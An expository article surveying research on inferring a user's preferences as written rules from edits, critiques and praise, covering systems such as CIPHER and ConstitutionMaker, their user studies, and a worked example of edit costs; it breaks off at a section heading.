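# Learning one user's preferences as written rules from edits and feedback

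## What it means to learn a user's preferences as written rules

Chatbots, writing assistants and coding agents run on large language models, and a company usually ships one model to all its customers. As Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Bother Me Again?*, the model's habits therefore suit an average user, and it tends to give long answers and to guess when asking a question would be better. Personalization research looks for ways to fit the assistant to one person instead. One way is to keep a list of written rules, sentences in ordinary language about what that person wants, such as "use bullet points in research notes". The user can type the rules herself, or a system can work them out from her reactions, so that she doesn't have to type them or know in advance what she wants.

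Suppose an assistant summarizes an encyclopedia article in one paragraph. The user wants notes, so she breaks the paragraph into bullet points and cuts a few words. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) start from a similar case in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. They argue that most users know little about how to phrase requests to a model, and that fixing a decent draft is often easier than asking again. The edit therefore costs the developers nothing to collect. But the user doesn't explain it, so the system must decide from the two versions of the text what, if anything, to remember about her. Her latent preference is what she wants but has not told the assistant.

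### From an edit to a rule and back

The system first records the context (the request and the material around it, here the article), the draft, and the user's version. The edit cost is the distance between the draft and the user's version. Researchers usually measure it as the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that turns one text into the other. If $y_t$ is the draft in round $t$ and $y'_t$ is the user's version, the edit cost of that round is $c_t = \Delta(y_t, y'_t)$, which is zero when the user leaves the draft unchanged. A good system keeps the sum of $c_t$ over all rounds low.

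The system then infers a preference by giving both versions to a language model and asking it to explain the difference. The model returns a sentence, perhaps "prefers bullet points". The wording of the instruction affects what the model records. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps a user plan outreach and write the emails, has a template that makes the model record the situation along with the change. One sample output notes that the user replaced "Best regards," with "Thanks," when first writing to Jack about available dates. For emails, the model must also check whether the edit concerns format or style, and if it does not, report that there is nothing to learn. This is a sensible precaution, because people also edit drafts to fix facts, and a corrected date should not become a standing rule.

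The rules can be stored in a plain text file. Gao and colleagues store each rule with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the context in which the rule arose, so that similar contexts have similar vectors. When a new request comes in, the system retrieves the rules from the closest stored contexts (one or five in their experiments) and, if there are several, has a model merge them into one description. The system adds this description to the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes, with an instruction to apply it. The assistant writes the next draft, the user edits it or leaves it unchanged, and the cycle repeats.

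A store that only grows will eventually contain contradictions. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for coding agents, compares each new correction with the existing rules, then reuses, revises or replaces one of them, or adds a new rule if none covers the case. *Reglos* (2026), a memory service for personal assistants, is more archival. It links each remembered fact to the messages it came from and records when the fact holds and when the system learned it.

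### What feedback leaves out

An edit shows exactly what the user was willing to accept, but not why. Other kinds of feedback contain some of the user's reasons but less detail about the result they would accept.

A rewrite meant to teach a system can look identical to an edit meant to produce a usable text. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for customizing chatbots in which the user rewrites a response to teach the bot something. That user presumably takes more care than someone who wants a usable email by noon, but the system still has to guess which changes were meant to teach it.

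In a critique, a user puts a complaint into words but may not say how to fix the problem. Petridis and colleagues give the example "I don't like how the chatbot didn't introduce itself", which leaves open when the bot should do so and what else the introduction should include. A usable principle, their word for a written rule inserted into a chatbot's prompt, specifies that the bot should introduce itself at the start of the conversation and state what it can help with. The eight professionals they first watched writing principles found this conversion hard, because a reaction to a response is often an intuition that the person has not yet put into words. Critiques in the chatbots of 2023 also lapsed when the conversation ended, so users had to repeat them. Some critiques, such as "No, that's wrong", give even less information for writing a rule. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable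 and Useful* (2024), a study of what people type to chatbots unprompted, separates users who point out an error and supply the fix from users who only point out the error.

When a user praises a whole response, any of its features may be the reason. ConstitutionMaker addresses this by letting the user pick from three possible reasons or write her own. Users also rarely give praise unprompted. The same study of spontaneous feedback counted only nine cases in its hand-annotated conversations.

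Corrections during a task usually include the remedy but tend to omit how widely it applies and how long it lasts. Zhou and colleagues give a paraphrased example from real work with a coding agent: "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." The wording of a request can show its scope. The instruction "be detailed this time" should leave a stored preference for short answers unchanged, whereas "from now on, be more detailed" should change it. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" expires when the refactor is finished, but "in this project, add no dependencies" still applies afterward. TellOnce makes no lasting rule when it cannot reliably determine the scope, so a user with a real but vaguely worded preference will have to repeat it.

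### One edit, several rules

The bullet points from the opening case fit at least five conclusions, which come apart as soon as the user asks for something else.

| What the system might conclude | Next encyclopedia article | Summary of a film review | Email to a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use bullet points | bullets | bullets | bullets |
| Use bullet points in summaries | bullets | bullets | prose |
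| Use bullet points for encyclopedia articles | bullets | prose | prose |
| Be shorter | short prose | short prose | short prose |
| Nothing, it was a one-off | prose | prose | prose |

The two versions of the text don't show which of these rows is right. The narrow rule is right for the user Gao and colleagues simulated with a language model, who wants bullets for encyclopedia pages, questions and answers for film reviews, and a casual tone in emails to colleagues. Systems that learned one rule for every kind of document worked poorly for this user, and their summaries needed more editing than those from a system that learned nothing.

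Further feedback narrows the choice, though this can be slow. If the assistant summarizes a film review in prose and the user doesn't edit it, the two broad bullet rules look wrong. But an assistant that has already adopted "use bullet points" won't write that prose summary, so it has to wait for the user to remove the bullets before it can discover the mistake.

Li and colleagues give some idea of how often scope could matter. They built four simulated users from characters in two American television comedies and set 14 preferences for each, once for work and once for private life. The preferences concerned how the assistant helps, such as how much it explains and when it acts without asking. The work and private settings differed in 18 of the 56 cases. This proportion should not be taken as an estimate for real people, because sitcom characters are not a sample of the public and the researchers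 filled in some settings themselves where the scripts offered no evidence. Agents that kept their memory in files chose the right preference more often than agents without memory but, as the table would lead us to expect, they also applied preferences in contexts where these did not belong.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that two options differ in many ways at once, so a choice between them does not reveal which difference mattered. Their example is a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume that she liked the small classes, not that she chose Brown because it comes earlier in the alphabet. Standard statistical models of preference treat all the differences as equally plausible causes, but language models that have to explain a choice in words do offer reasonable explanations. This seems to me the best argument for writing the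 inferred preference as a sentence. Its weakness is that a reasonable explanation is one that would hold for most people, while personalization is meant for cases where the user differs from most people.

### Where the learning is kept

The three common ways to adapt a general model to one user differ in where they store knowledge about that user.

Prompting means putting instructions into the text that the model reads. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. The instructions work only while they are in the prompt, so something outside the model has to store them and insert them each time. Written rules work this way. For the user with the bullet points, the store contains a line such as "bullet points for encyclopedia articles", and she could in principle read it there.

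In-context learning also leaves the weights unchanged, but the prompt contains past examples instead of a rule. For example, the model might receive five old drafts with the user's edited versions and continue the pattern. The user can read this archive of drafts and edits too, but it contains no explicit statement of what the model infers from them. The examples also make prompts longer, and longer prompts cost more to run.

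Fine-tuning trains a model further by changing its weights. A single edit can provide training data in several forms, as the subtitle of *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), "A Medley of Preference, Supervision, and Reward", suggests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the user's version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both versions and trains the model to make the user's version more likely than the draft. The amount of editing can also serve as a score. Whatever the model learns about the user this way is stored in the weights, where neither the user nor the developers can read it.

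Gao and colleagues give two reasons against fine-tuning a model for each person. The cost grows with the number of users, and further training can invalidate the safety tests a company runs before release. They concede that training small add-on modules costs less than full retraining but does not remove the safety concern. By contrast, Petridis and colleagues describe fine-tuning on a larger set of examples as the more robust way to steer a chatbot. Models also don't always follow rules in a prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that a coding agent may retrieve a rule, even repeat it in its plan, and then finish the job without following it.

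### Principles for everyone

Written rules had a well-known use in AI before anyone applied them to single users in this way. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a model to be harmless using about ten written principles and no human labels for harmful output. In the first stage, the model answered a provocative request, criticized its answer against one principle and rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model judged which of two answers better satisfied a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on those judgments and used its scores to train the fine-tuned model further. The principles are readable, but what the model learns from them is stored in its weights.

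The practice has since moved away from short rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2023) lists dozens of one-sentence principles for the assistant Claude and mentions that much longer and more specific ones tended to generalize worse. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version that sets out its intentions and the reasons behind them. A spokesperson told *Fortune* (Nolan, 2026) that models need to understand why the company wants a behavior. By contrast, the professionals whom Petridis and colleagues observed generally got better results from concrete principles that stated what to do and when. This may be because a broad value has to cover situations its writers did not foresee, while a rule about one person's notes mostly has to cover those notes.

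*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, reverses the process by inferring principles from many people's choices between pairs of responses. A choice gives less information than an edit, because it ranks two texts without showing how to improve either. A language model proposes principles that would explain each choice, and the method groups similar proposals and keeps those that, when tested, help a model reproduce the original choices. Formally, the method looks for the list $c$ of at most $n$ principles that gives the highest agreement between the people's choices and the choices a model makes when it follows $c$. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the choices in a public dataset so that the model's default judgments would be misleading. With principles from 324 such pairs, the model agreed with 61% of unseen choices, against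 34% without them. Findeis and colleagues call their principles a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data. More than one list of rules can therefore fit even hundreds of choices, and far more lists can fit a single user's few edits. The researchers also try the method on individual users, where the problem of the bullet points comes up again.

### Three questions for the evidence

The case for learning one person's rules rests on three claims that need separate tests. The first is that the assistant adapts, so that the user has less to correct next month than this month, and less than she would have with in-context learning or fine-tuning. The second is that she can see what the system has learned. This requires a readable store, but that may not be enough, since she also has to find the rule, understand it and recognize her own preference in it, and the rule has to actually drive the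 output. The third is that she can change what the system has learned. Reglos gives users control over the record by letting them inspect, correct, delete and undo any memory. Whether they also control the assistant depends on whether the model follows the corrected record, and Zhou and colleagues' agents show that it may not.

Researchers have not tested the three claims equally. Gao and colleagues, for instance, present all three as advantages of their approach. They measured how much editing the output still needed, how often people preferred it, and how closely the inferred rules matched the hidden preference, but nobody in their experiments looked at the stored rules and corrected one.

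## User studies of a tool that turns feedback into principles

Petridis and colleagues at Google Research released ConstitutionMaker in October 2023. The tool shows each principle as soon as a language model writes it, and the user can edit the wording. Systems that silently infer rules from edits skip this step. Although ConstitutionMaker's users know they are writing rules and can read each one, some of the rules are still flawed.

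### The rules people wanted to write

The researchers began with a one-hour workshop for eight people at a large technology company, two designers and six software engineers, all with some experience writing prompts. Each participant picked a chatbot to build and spent 25 minutes writing principles for it in an early version of the tool, which did not help with the wording. The chatbots included a chemistry tutor, a travel agent and the manager of a role-playing game. The workshop and some follow-up sessions produced 79 principles.

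Petridis and colleagues sorted the principles by when they apply. Unconditional principles apply to every reply. They set the bot's personality ("Act grumpy all the time"), its subject ("Don't talk about anything but planning a vacation"), or the form of its answers ("Limit responses to 20 words"). Conditional principles apply only in certain situations. The condition can depend on the whole conversation so far ("Generate an itinerary after all the information has been collected"), the user's latest message (a food bot's rule to avoid the cuisine the user ate last night), or what the bot is about to do ("When providing a list of suggestions, use free text rather than bullet points").

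A principle's condition states when the principle applies, so the user with the bullet points needs a conditional principle. Writing one is like programming, because the author names a condition and says what should happen when it holds. Unlike in a program, a language model determines whether the condition holds, and it can be wrong.

Some conditional principles also take several turns to carry out. For example, one participant wanted a role-playing bot to put small obstacles in the player's way and never let him succeed on the first attempt. One reply isn't enough to tell whether the bot is following that rule. The researchers don't report how many of the 79 principles were of each type, so the classification shows the range of rules people write but not which types are common.

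Participants had trouble even before they began wording a principle, because the bots' replies were usually passable and better ones were hard to imagine. When a reply did bother them, they had to put their reaction into words and then turn those words into an instruction for a model. Once they had several principles, they wanted to switch individual ones on and off to see what each did, but the early version of the tool didn't allow that.

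### From a reaction to a principle

At every turn, ConstitutionMaker shows the user three candidate replies to compare. These are the model's top three completions of a prompt that combines a description of the bot's purpose, the current principles and the conversation so far. If the conversation outgrows the prompt, the tool drops the oldest turns. The user can rewind the conversation and get new replies to check whether a new principle has had any effect.

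Under each reply, the user can choose kudos, critique or rewrite. If she chooses kudos or critique, the model lists three reasons why the reply is good or bad, using a prompt with a few worked examples. She picks one or types her own. The tool then uses a second prompt to turn the reason and the conversation history into a principle, which it adds to the bot's prompt. After a critique, it also generates three new replies straight away.

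One participant's critique shows what the second prompt contributes. When she told VacationBot, a travel-planning bot, that she was planning a week in Japan, it immediately produced a complete seven-day itinerary. She wrote, "This response is bad because it does not take into account the user's interests." Her critique didn't say what the bot should have done, or when. The resulting principle added both, requiring the bot to ask about the user's interests when the user mentions a location, before it provides an itinerary. The participant was pleased, and said the tool put things into words a little better than she could.

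She had complained about interests, however, and the model chose when the rule would apply. Her complaint would also fit a rule for all itineraries, or one for long trips only. Read literally, the rule would apply even when a user mentions in passing that she once lived in Osaka. The participant could see this wording and accepted it, but twenty minutes with one bot gave her little chance to find out where the rule would go wrong.

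Rewrites come without a reason, so the prompt makes the model first write a "thought" about how the original and rewritten replies differ, and then a principle based on that thought. Petridis and colleagues found that these principles captured the difference better than those from earlier versions of the prompt, though they give no figures. In *Roleplay-doh*, Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that uses the same three kinds of feedback to help counselors build simulated patients for novices to practice with. In early tests, GPT-3.5 was good enough to turn praise and critiques into principles. For rewrites, they used the stronger GPT-4 and also had it explain the difference first.

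The prompts share a worked example that makes the three routes easy to compare. A helper tells a discouraged patient that she is a great, capable person. The critique prompt shows a patient who agrees at once and feels much better, followed by the complaint that encouragement doesn't work so quickly. The kudos prompt shows a hesitant patient and praises the self-doubt. The rewrite prompt shows the cheerful reply next to a hesitant one. All three examples end in the same principle, that the patient should respond to encouraging words with hesitancy. For the rewrite, the model has to identify hesitancy as the relevant change without being told. The rewritten reply is also much shorter, so the principle could as easily have been "be brief".

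### Fourteen people and two chatbots

Petridis and colleagues then tested ConstitutionMaker with 14 designers, software engineers, data scientists and user researchers at a large technology company, all of whom had written at least a few prompts. In this within-subjects study, each participant used both the full tool and a version that showed one reply at a time and left them to write their own principles, though they could still rewind. Participants spent 20 minutes with each version, using one to work on VacationBot and the other to work on FoodBot, a meal planner. The researchers balanced the order of the versions and which bot was paired with each. They asked participants to act as the bot's designer and encouraged them to write at least ten principles per bot, but only ones that would be useful to future users.

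Afterward, participants rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Four of the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Statement | Full tool | Version without the features | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| My rules can effectively guide the bot | 5.79 | 4.00 | .007 |
| Converting my feedback into rules was easy | 5.86 | 3.93 | .006 |
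| I could write rules quickly and efficiently | 5.86 | 3.64 | .004 |
| I had to work very hard mentally | 3.00 | 5.21 | .002 |

The fifth statement was about diversity, or whether participants felt they could think of more varied rules. The difference between the two versions was not significant (p = .06), but with 14 people this is weak evidence either way and doesn't show that the versions were equally good. Participants felt they had been fairly creative without help too. Twelve of the 14 preferred the full tool.

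Participants also produced more principles with the full tool, averaging 6.78 per chatbot against 4.42 without it (p < .001). Of the 95 principles from the full tool, 40 (42.1%) came from kudos, 28 (29.5%) from critiques and 13 (13.6%) from rewrites. Participants wrote the other 14 (14.7%) by hand. Kudos account for the entire difference, because without them the full tool would have produced 55 principles, or about 3.9 per chatbot, which is fewer than participants wrote unaided.

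Whether those additional rules are worth having is debatable. With the simpler version, participants mostly wrote a rule when the bot did something wrong. One explained, "If it's already doing the right thing it doesn't need a rule from me." But a model's replies vary, and a good feature of one reply may be missing from the next. Another participant had told VacationBot that she was traveling with two young children. When she later asked about hikes, only one of the three replies mentioned that the hikes suited young children. She gave that reply kudos, and said afterward that in the simpler version she sometimes didn't know what she was missing.

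The paper should pay more attention to where the reasons came from. For 37 of the 40 kudos, the participant picked a reason that the model had written. For critiques, participants wrote 20 of the 28 reasons themselves. Almost half of all the principles (45 of 95) started from a reason the model had proposed. Petridis and colleagues think the suggestions help people put intuitions into words, and one of their examples supports this. A participant asked FoodBot which pizzeria on a list had the best thin crust, and it named one. He disliked the answer without knowing why until he saw the suggested complaint that the bot had given no information about the other pizzerias. But he described the suggestions as giving him "at least one of many potential reasons". The study could not distinguish people who recognized their own reason in the list from people who settled for a plausible one. If people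 often settle, the principles record the model's guess about what people usually mind.

Rewrites were the least popular kind of feedback. Participants found them cumbersome and preferred to describe what they liked or disliked. This suggests that few people will rewrite text just to teach a system. It is only weak evidence against learning from edits in general, because someone who needs to send an email will correct the draft anyway.

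### Vague, over-specific and conflicting principles

Participants had trouble writing principles at the right level of detail. Their principles tended to be too vague in the simpler version and too specific in the other. In the simpler version, people chatted with the bot much as an ordinary user would and wrote principles in the same conversational way. One told FoodBot, "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences," because he wanted it to ask about preferences and allergies before drawing up a meal plan. Vague principles like this often didn't change the bot's replies, which frustrated the people who wrote them.

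The full tool occasionally produced principles that were too specific. One participant liked that VacationBot asked questions to narrow down his options, which no principle had told it to do. The kudos he chose praised the bot for asking about his budget before recommending a destination, and the tool turned this into the principle "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options." From then on, the bot asked only about the budget.

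This kind of mistake is unsurprising because the tool's prompts are designed to produce specific, conditional principles. But the tool could also generalize broadly. When the parent above praised the reply that mentioned young children, the tool gave her the principle "Consider information previously inputted by the user when providing recommendations." This principle doesn't mention children and is hardly more concrete than the rule about dietary preferences. The model had written a narrow rule about budgets from one approved reply and a broad rule about everything the user had said from another. The bullet-point example allowed the same choices of scope, and here the user had even given a reason.

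Rules conflicted in both versions. A participant asked VacationBot for dog-friendly hotels, got three and wanted more, so he wrote "Provide >= 10 recommendations." Later in the conversation he asked which option the bot recommended and got a list of the merits of each. He then added, "If I ask for a recommendation, give *1* recommendation only." After that the bot alternated between the two rules. Each rule was right for the moment when he wrote it, since people want many options while they explore and a single answer when they decide, but the first rule had no condition limiting it to exploring.

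Petridis and colleagues trace these mistakes to the way people worked. Participants switched between using the bot and designing it, and they gave feedback on single replies. One participant suggested going through a whole conversation as a user before writing any principles. The researchers also propose remedies that they didn't build. A model could generate clarifying questions for the author, such as which follow-up questions the bot should ask. It could compare the principles two at a time and flag contradictions, or simulate users with different needs so that the author sees how the rules work in situations she wouldn't have tried. Seven principles make only 21 pairs, so comparing them would take little compute and would probably have caught the conflict between the rules about ten recommendations and one recommendation. It wouldn't have caught the budget rule, because that rule conflicted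 with the bot's default behavior, which wasn't on the list.

Participants also doubted that every preference was best written as a sentence. One found it odd to use words to shorten the bot's answers, since a length slider would do this without any interpretation. He would rather have given an example to show how a reply should be laid out. Another noticed that her principles applied to different stages of the conversation and seemed hard to relate to each other as a list. She wanted to draw the conversation as branching paths that depended on what the user did.

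The researchers concede that a good set of principles often isn't enough to steer a model reliably. As the list grows, the model may stop applying the older ones. For future work, they suggest using the principles to generate training data and fine-tuning the model on it, as in Constitutional AI.

### What the comparison leaves open

On the questionnaire, participants said they thought the bot followed their principles better with the full tool when they rewound the conversation, but nobody counted how often it did, and nobody rated the results without knowing which version had produced each principle. The participants almost certainly noticed which version was the complete one. The number of principles they wrote is a weak measure of quality too, since the researchers had encouraged them to write at least ten. *ConstitutionMaker* also doesn't test principles in a fine-tuned model, a gap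 that *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing constitutions for models, mentions in its review of earlier research.

The full tool differed from the simpler version in two ways, by offering help with writing principles and by showing three replies, so the study can't separate their effects. Some of the benefit may have come just from seeing alternatives, which would be much easier to add to an ordinary chatbot.

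Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, describe ConstitutionMaker as a tool for personalization, and its design suits that purpose. But in the comparison, prompt-literate employees of one company wrote rules for a chatbot's future users, and did not have to use the chatbot themselves afterward. Guessing what strangers want is a different task from noticing what annoys you. Some participants forgot they were writing for others, as the rule beginning "If I ask for a recommendation" shows. Petridis and colleagues chose vacations and food as topics because most people know something about them, but acknowledge that participants may not have had strong opinions on either. People with firm habits might gain less from suggested reasons, or reject more of them.

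### Whether the chatbot follows the principles

Louie and colleagues give some reason to be wary of the self-reports. Six experienced counselors first tried their tool, which put the principles into a prompt for GPT-4, and found it easy to use and effective at guiding the simulated patient. Four of the researchers then talked with four of the patients the counselors had made and rated each of the 276 replies. They rated 55 replies (20%) as no better than moderately good at following the principles and fitting the conversation. The raters were co-authors, only one person scored each reply, and some of the faults were awkward phrasing that broke no rule, such as a "Hi" in the middle of a conversation. Even so, a high score for "my rules can effectively guide the bot" doesn't establish that they do.

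Two of the causes they identified concern the principles. GPT-4 struggled when there were many principles or when one principle combined several demands. It also applied conditional principles in the wrong situations. For instance, it responded with hesitancy when nobody had said anything encouraging, treating a rule that is conditional in ConstitutionMaker's classification as if it were unconditional.

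The tool has the model check its own draft against the principles. The model splits each principle into yes-or-no questions, decides which ones apply to the situation, and rewrites the reply if the answer to any of those is no. Three counselors compared the replies on 40 turns chosen because they contained errors. By majority vote, the checked reply followed the principles better in 35% of cases and worse in 5%. On 50 randomly chosen turns, it did better in 14% and worse in 4%, and most of the rest were ties. The counselors didn't always prefer the reply that followed the principles more closely. One ranked a reply third for following the principles but still found it the most realistic, which suggests that the written principles left out part of what counselors were looking for.

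In the main study, 25 counseling experts each recreated a difficult case from their own past. Each could compare the simulated patient with a real person they remembered, a standard that the designers of VacationBot had lacked. Louie and colleagues reused four of ConstitutionMaker's questions and got similar answers: 6.04 for guiding the patient effectively, 6.12 for ease, 6.3 for efficiency and 3.20 for mental demand. The study did not compare these ratings with ratings of a version without the feedback features.

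The experts also compared the patient with principles to one based only on a written description of the case. On a seven-point scale, the patient with principles scored 0.80 points higher for authenticity and 0.76 higher for resemblance to the case. But every participant first talked to the patient without principles for 10 minutes and then spent 30 minutes improving the one with principles, so order and effort may explain part of the gain. When five of the counselors judged transcripts without knowing which was which, the advantage in authenticity shrank to 0.31 but was still significant, as were the gains on three of the other five measures. The judges agreed little on which patient was better (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.046 to 0.232, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In one pair, a judge found the patient with principles formulaic and robotic, but its creator thought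 it talked like an actual person.

This disagreement is less of a problem for personalization, because we would expect a rule that captures something individual to please its author more than a stranger. The counselors' principles also conflicted, with twelve patients having rules to ask for advice and three having rules to share feelings without seeking solutions. But the creators had just spent half an hour on their patients, and the study design makes it impossible to tell a better fit from pride in the work.

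### How closely people check the rules they approve

Showing a rule to the user protects her only if she reads it critically. Feng and colleagues observed 22 experts in mental health and law, working in small groups, as they wrote policies for how a model should answer the public. When a group edited a reply in the tool, a model proposed a policy statement meant to bring future replies closer to the edited one. The experts accepted every proposal. One explained that the suggestions were useful even when they "weren't necessarily dead on", because they prompted other ideas. Accepting every proposal is sensible in a workshop meant to generate ideas, but it would be a poor habit with an assistant that starts following each rule immediately.

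The groups also used a simpler editor without these features. Of the statements they wrote with the full tool, 51.9% were new compared with existing published policies, against 18.2% with the simpler one. Models flagged statements that might be new, and two members of the research team made the final decisions, though they had agreed only moderately in their initial judgments. The full tool seems to have led the groups to write different rules, but when experts from other groups rated how important the policies were and how much they agreed with them, the ratings did not differ significantly between the tools.

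The pattern is similar outside AI assistants. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026) reports that administrators of WhatsApp groups often accepted a chatbot's first draft of their group's rules after superficial changes, such as friendlier language or a shorter list. Several were annoyed by long, repetitive lists and asked for generic rules to be removed. They also wanted to select and modify a single rule, and found it hard to see what had changed between versions. Because these rules govern people, the study doesn't show whether a model would obey them. But generic rules are what one would expect from a model that fills gaps with what most people want.

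Counselors in Louie and colleagues' study intervened somewhat more, editing 11.4% of 123 principles by hand, or about 14. The other 109 may have been right, or just good enough that the counselors didn't bother to edit them. Some complaints suggest that editing was hard. One counselor found it difficult to frame her feedback as a general rule when she objected to a particular part of a reply. Another kept giving the same feedback because the patient's behavior didn't change, and the tool kept producing principles much like the ones he already had. He needed a better version of an old principle, but the tool could only add new ones.

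The later evidence is most encouraging for revision. *iRULER* (2026) describes a tool that helps people write rubrics (lists of criteria with described levels), which a model uses to score and improve their texts. In a test of rubric writing, its rubrics scored higher than those from two comparison tools on every criterion of a separate rubric for judging rubrics, so the evidence goes beyond the writers' own satisfaction. Six people then used the whole system and revised about twice before they were satisfied. Their rubrics gained 7.5 points out of 100 between the first and final version, and their texts gained 10.5. With six people and no comparison group, these gains show only that the work improved during revision.

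Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZORO*, tracked rules across two programming tasks, which twelve experienced developers each completed with a coding agent. The agent had to give evidence that it was following the rules they selected. When developers disliked how the agent had applied a rule, they attached a note to that instance. After the task, a model proposed a new wording that they could accept, edit or reject. The developers used 56 rules in both tasks. The agent applied 43 correctly the first time, and the developers refined the other 13. In the second task, the agent applied 12 of those 13 correctly. Over all rules, the pass rate rose from 77.9% to 94.4%.

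Some of the 13 would probably have done better on a second try without any change, and no comparison group kept its rules unchanged. Still, this study is closer than ConstitutionMaker's comparison to a person adapting her own assistant, because seven of the twelve developers brought their own projects and rules and intended to use the code. The notes also addressed the problem of scope, because each was tied to a case in which the rule had failed, whereas a ConstitutionMaker principle began with a single reply and had no record of how it worked later. Checking took effort, since the plans contained 10 to 15 rules each, many with evidence to read. Five of the developers reported a higher mental load from all the text and from switching between the agent and the tool.

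## Learning rules from edits with simulated users

ConstitutionMaker's users had to stop and give feedback before the tool could write a rule. Gao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) wanted to learn from the edits a user makes anyway. To test this, they needed a user who would edit hundreds of texts and whose true preferences they already knew, so they had the language model GPT-4 simulate one. They named the learning problem PRELUDE and their method CIPHER.

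### The learning problem

PRELUDE stands for "PREference Learning from User's Direct Edits". It divides the work of user and assistant into rounds, numbered from $t = 1$ to $T$. In each round:

1. The user presents a context $x_t$, such as an article to summarize.
2. The system infers a preference description $f_t$ from this context and from the history $\{(x_\ell, y_\ell, y'_\ell)\}_{\ell=1}^{t-1}$, which contains every earlier context, draft and edited version.
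3. The assistant writes a draft $y_t$ from $x_t$ and $f_t$.
4. The user turns the draft into $y'_t$. Her latent preference $f^*_t$ guides her.
5. The system incurs the edit cost $c_t = \Delta(y_t, y'_t)$.

PRELUDE scores a system by its total edit cost $\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$, which includes edits to the bad early drafts from which the system learns. Researchers usually train a system first and then score it on new cases. The systems compared all use the same model and differ only in what they put into its prompt.

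The latent preference has a subscript because it can change from round to round, depending on the context. Gao and colleagues mention that real preferences may also drift over time or depend on facts the assistant can't see, but their simulated user's preferences do neither. They conjecture that the edits are driven by a preference that can be put into words, and they assume that a system with the right description of it would get the fewest edits possible. That minimum may be above zero, since the model may apply a correct description badly. They measure it with an oracle, a system that receives the true preference in every round.

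Edit cost is a rough measure of effort. Deleting a 100-token paragraph counts as 100, though it takes a person only a couple of keystrokes, and replacing one word counts as 1, even if she spends ten minutes looking for the right replacement.

### How CIPHER works

CIPHER (Consolidates Induced Preferences based on Historical Edits with Retrieval) keeps the store of rules and vectors described in the first section. Its settings are the function $\phi$ that computes the vectors, the number $k$ of stored descriptions to retrieve, and a threshold $\delta$ below which an edit is too small to learn from. Its store starts out empty. A round then goes like this:

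1. **Embed.** CIPHER computes the vector $\phi(x_t)$ of the new context. The researchers tried two older, smaller language models for this, MPNET and BERT.
2. **Retrieve.** It finds the $k$ stored contexts whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to $\phi(x_t)$, a measure that is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Early on, when the store holds fewer than $k$ entries, it takes them all. In the first round there are none, and $f_1$ is empty.
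3. **Merge.** If $k$ is greater than 1, the language model condenses the retrieved descriptions into a single description $f_t$.
4. **Generate.** The model writes the draft $y_t$ with $f_t$ in its prompt.
5. **Measure.** The user edits the draft, and CIPHER computes $c_t$.
6. **Learn.** CIPHER stores the vector $\phi(x_t)$ together with a description $\tilde f_t$, which it chooses as follows:

$$\tilde f_t = \begin{cases} f_t & \text{if } c_t \le \delta \\ \text{the model's explanation of the change from } y_t \text{ to } y'_t & \text{if } c_t > \delta \end{cases}$$

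A round needs at most three calls to the language model, one each for merging, writing and explaining. The store contains vectors and short phrases but not the documents, so it stays small.

The prompts matter more than the description of the algorithm suggests. The prompt for explaining an edit calls for a short phrase describing the user's "generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting", limited to preferences "that are widely used". This presumably keeps the model from turning a quirk of one text into a rule, but it also strengthens the model's tendency to explain a choice by what most people would want. The merging prompt calls for another short phrase, with the preferences that occur most often among the retrieved ones. It describes those preferences as having served successfully for similar documents, which isn't quite true, because a description that CIPHER has just inferred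 from a large edit hasn't guided any draft yet.

### Why a small edit leaves the rule alone

The following two rounds are invented. Words, bullets and punctuation marks each count as one token, and $k$ and $\delta$ are both 2. The store holds three entries: "short sentences" from an article about a river, "plain words" from an article about a mountain, and "questions and answers" from a film review.

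The user asks for a summary of an encyclopedia article about a lake. The river and the mountain are the nearest contexts, and the model merges their descriptions into "short sentences, plain words". The assistant writes:

> The lake is deep and cold.

The user changes this to:

> • deep • cold

The edit cost is 5, the fewest token edits that turn the draft into the new version: replacing "The" with a bullet, deleting "lake" and "is", replacing "and" with a bullet, and deleting the full stop. This exceeds the threshold, so CIPHER prompts the model to explain the change, gets "bullet points", and stores that phrase with the vector for the lake.

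Next the user wants a summary of an article about a glacier. The nearest contexts are now the lake and the river, and their descriptions merge into "short bullet points". The assistant writes "• slow • blue ice" and the user deletes "ice". The cost is 1, so CIPHER stores "short bullet points" unchanged with the vector for the glacier. If CIPHER had instead asked the model to explain the edit, the model would have compared two almost identical texts and probably answered that the user has no particular preference. CIPHER would then have stored "no preference" for the glacier, even though its rule had worked, and retrieved that for the next article about ice. An absence of edits is evidence for the description that produced the draft, but the two texts don't contain that description.

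Because of the threshold, CIPHER can miss preferences that appear only in small edits. In the email from the first section, the user replaced "Best regards," with "Thanks,". The edit cost is only 2, so in this example CIPHER would learn nothing from the change, although it shows a clear personal preference. When the user leaves a draft unedited, CIPHER also treats the whole preference description behind it as correct, including any part that had no effect on the draft.

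The first invented round shows another weakness, which Gao and colleagues don't discuss. The model explains the change from the draft to the edited version without seeing $f_t$, so the new entry omits whatever the assistant was already doing right. The lake draft already had short sentences and plain words, so the edit changed neither, and its entry reads only "bullet points". Merging several neighbors can restore what was omitted, as the river's entry did in the second round, but with $k = 1$ there is nothing to merge.

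### Nine kinds of document and a simulated editor

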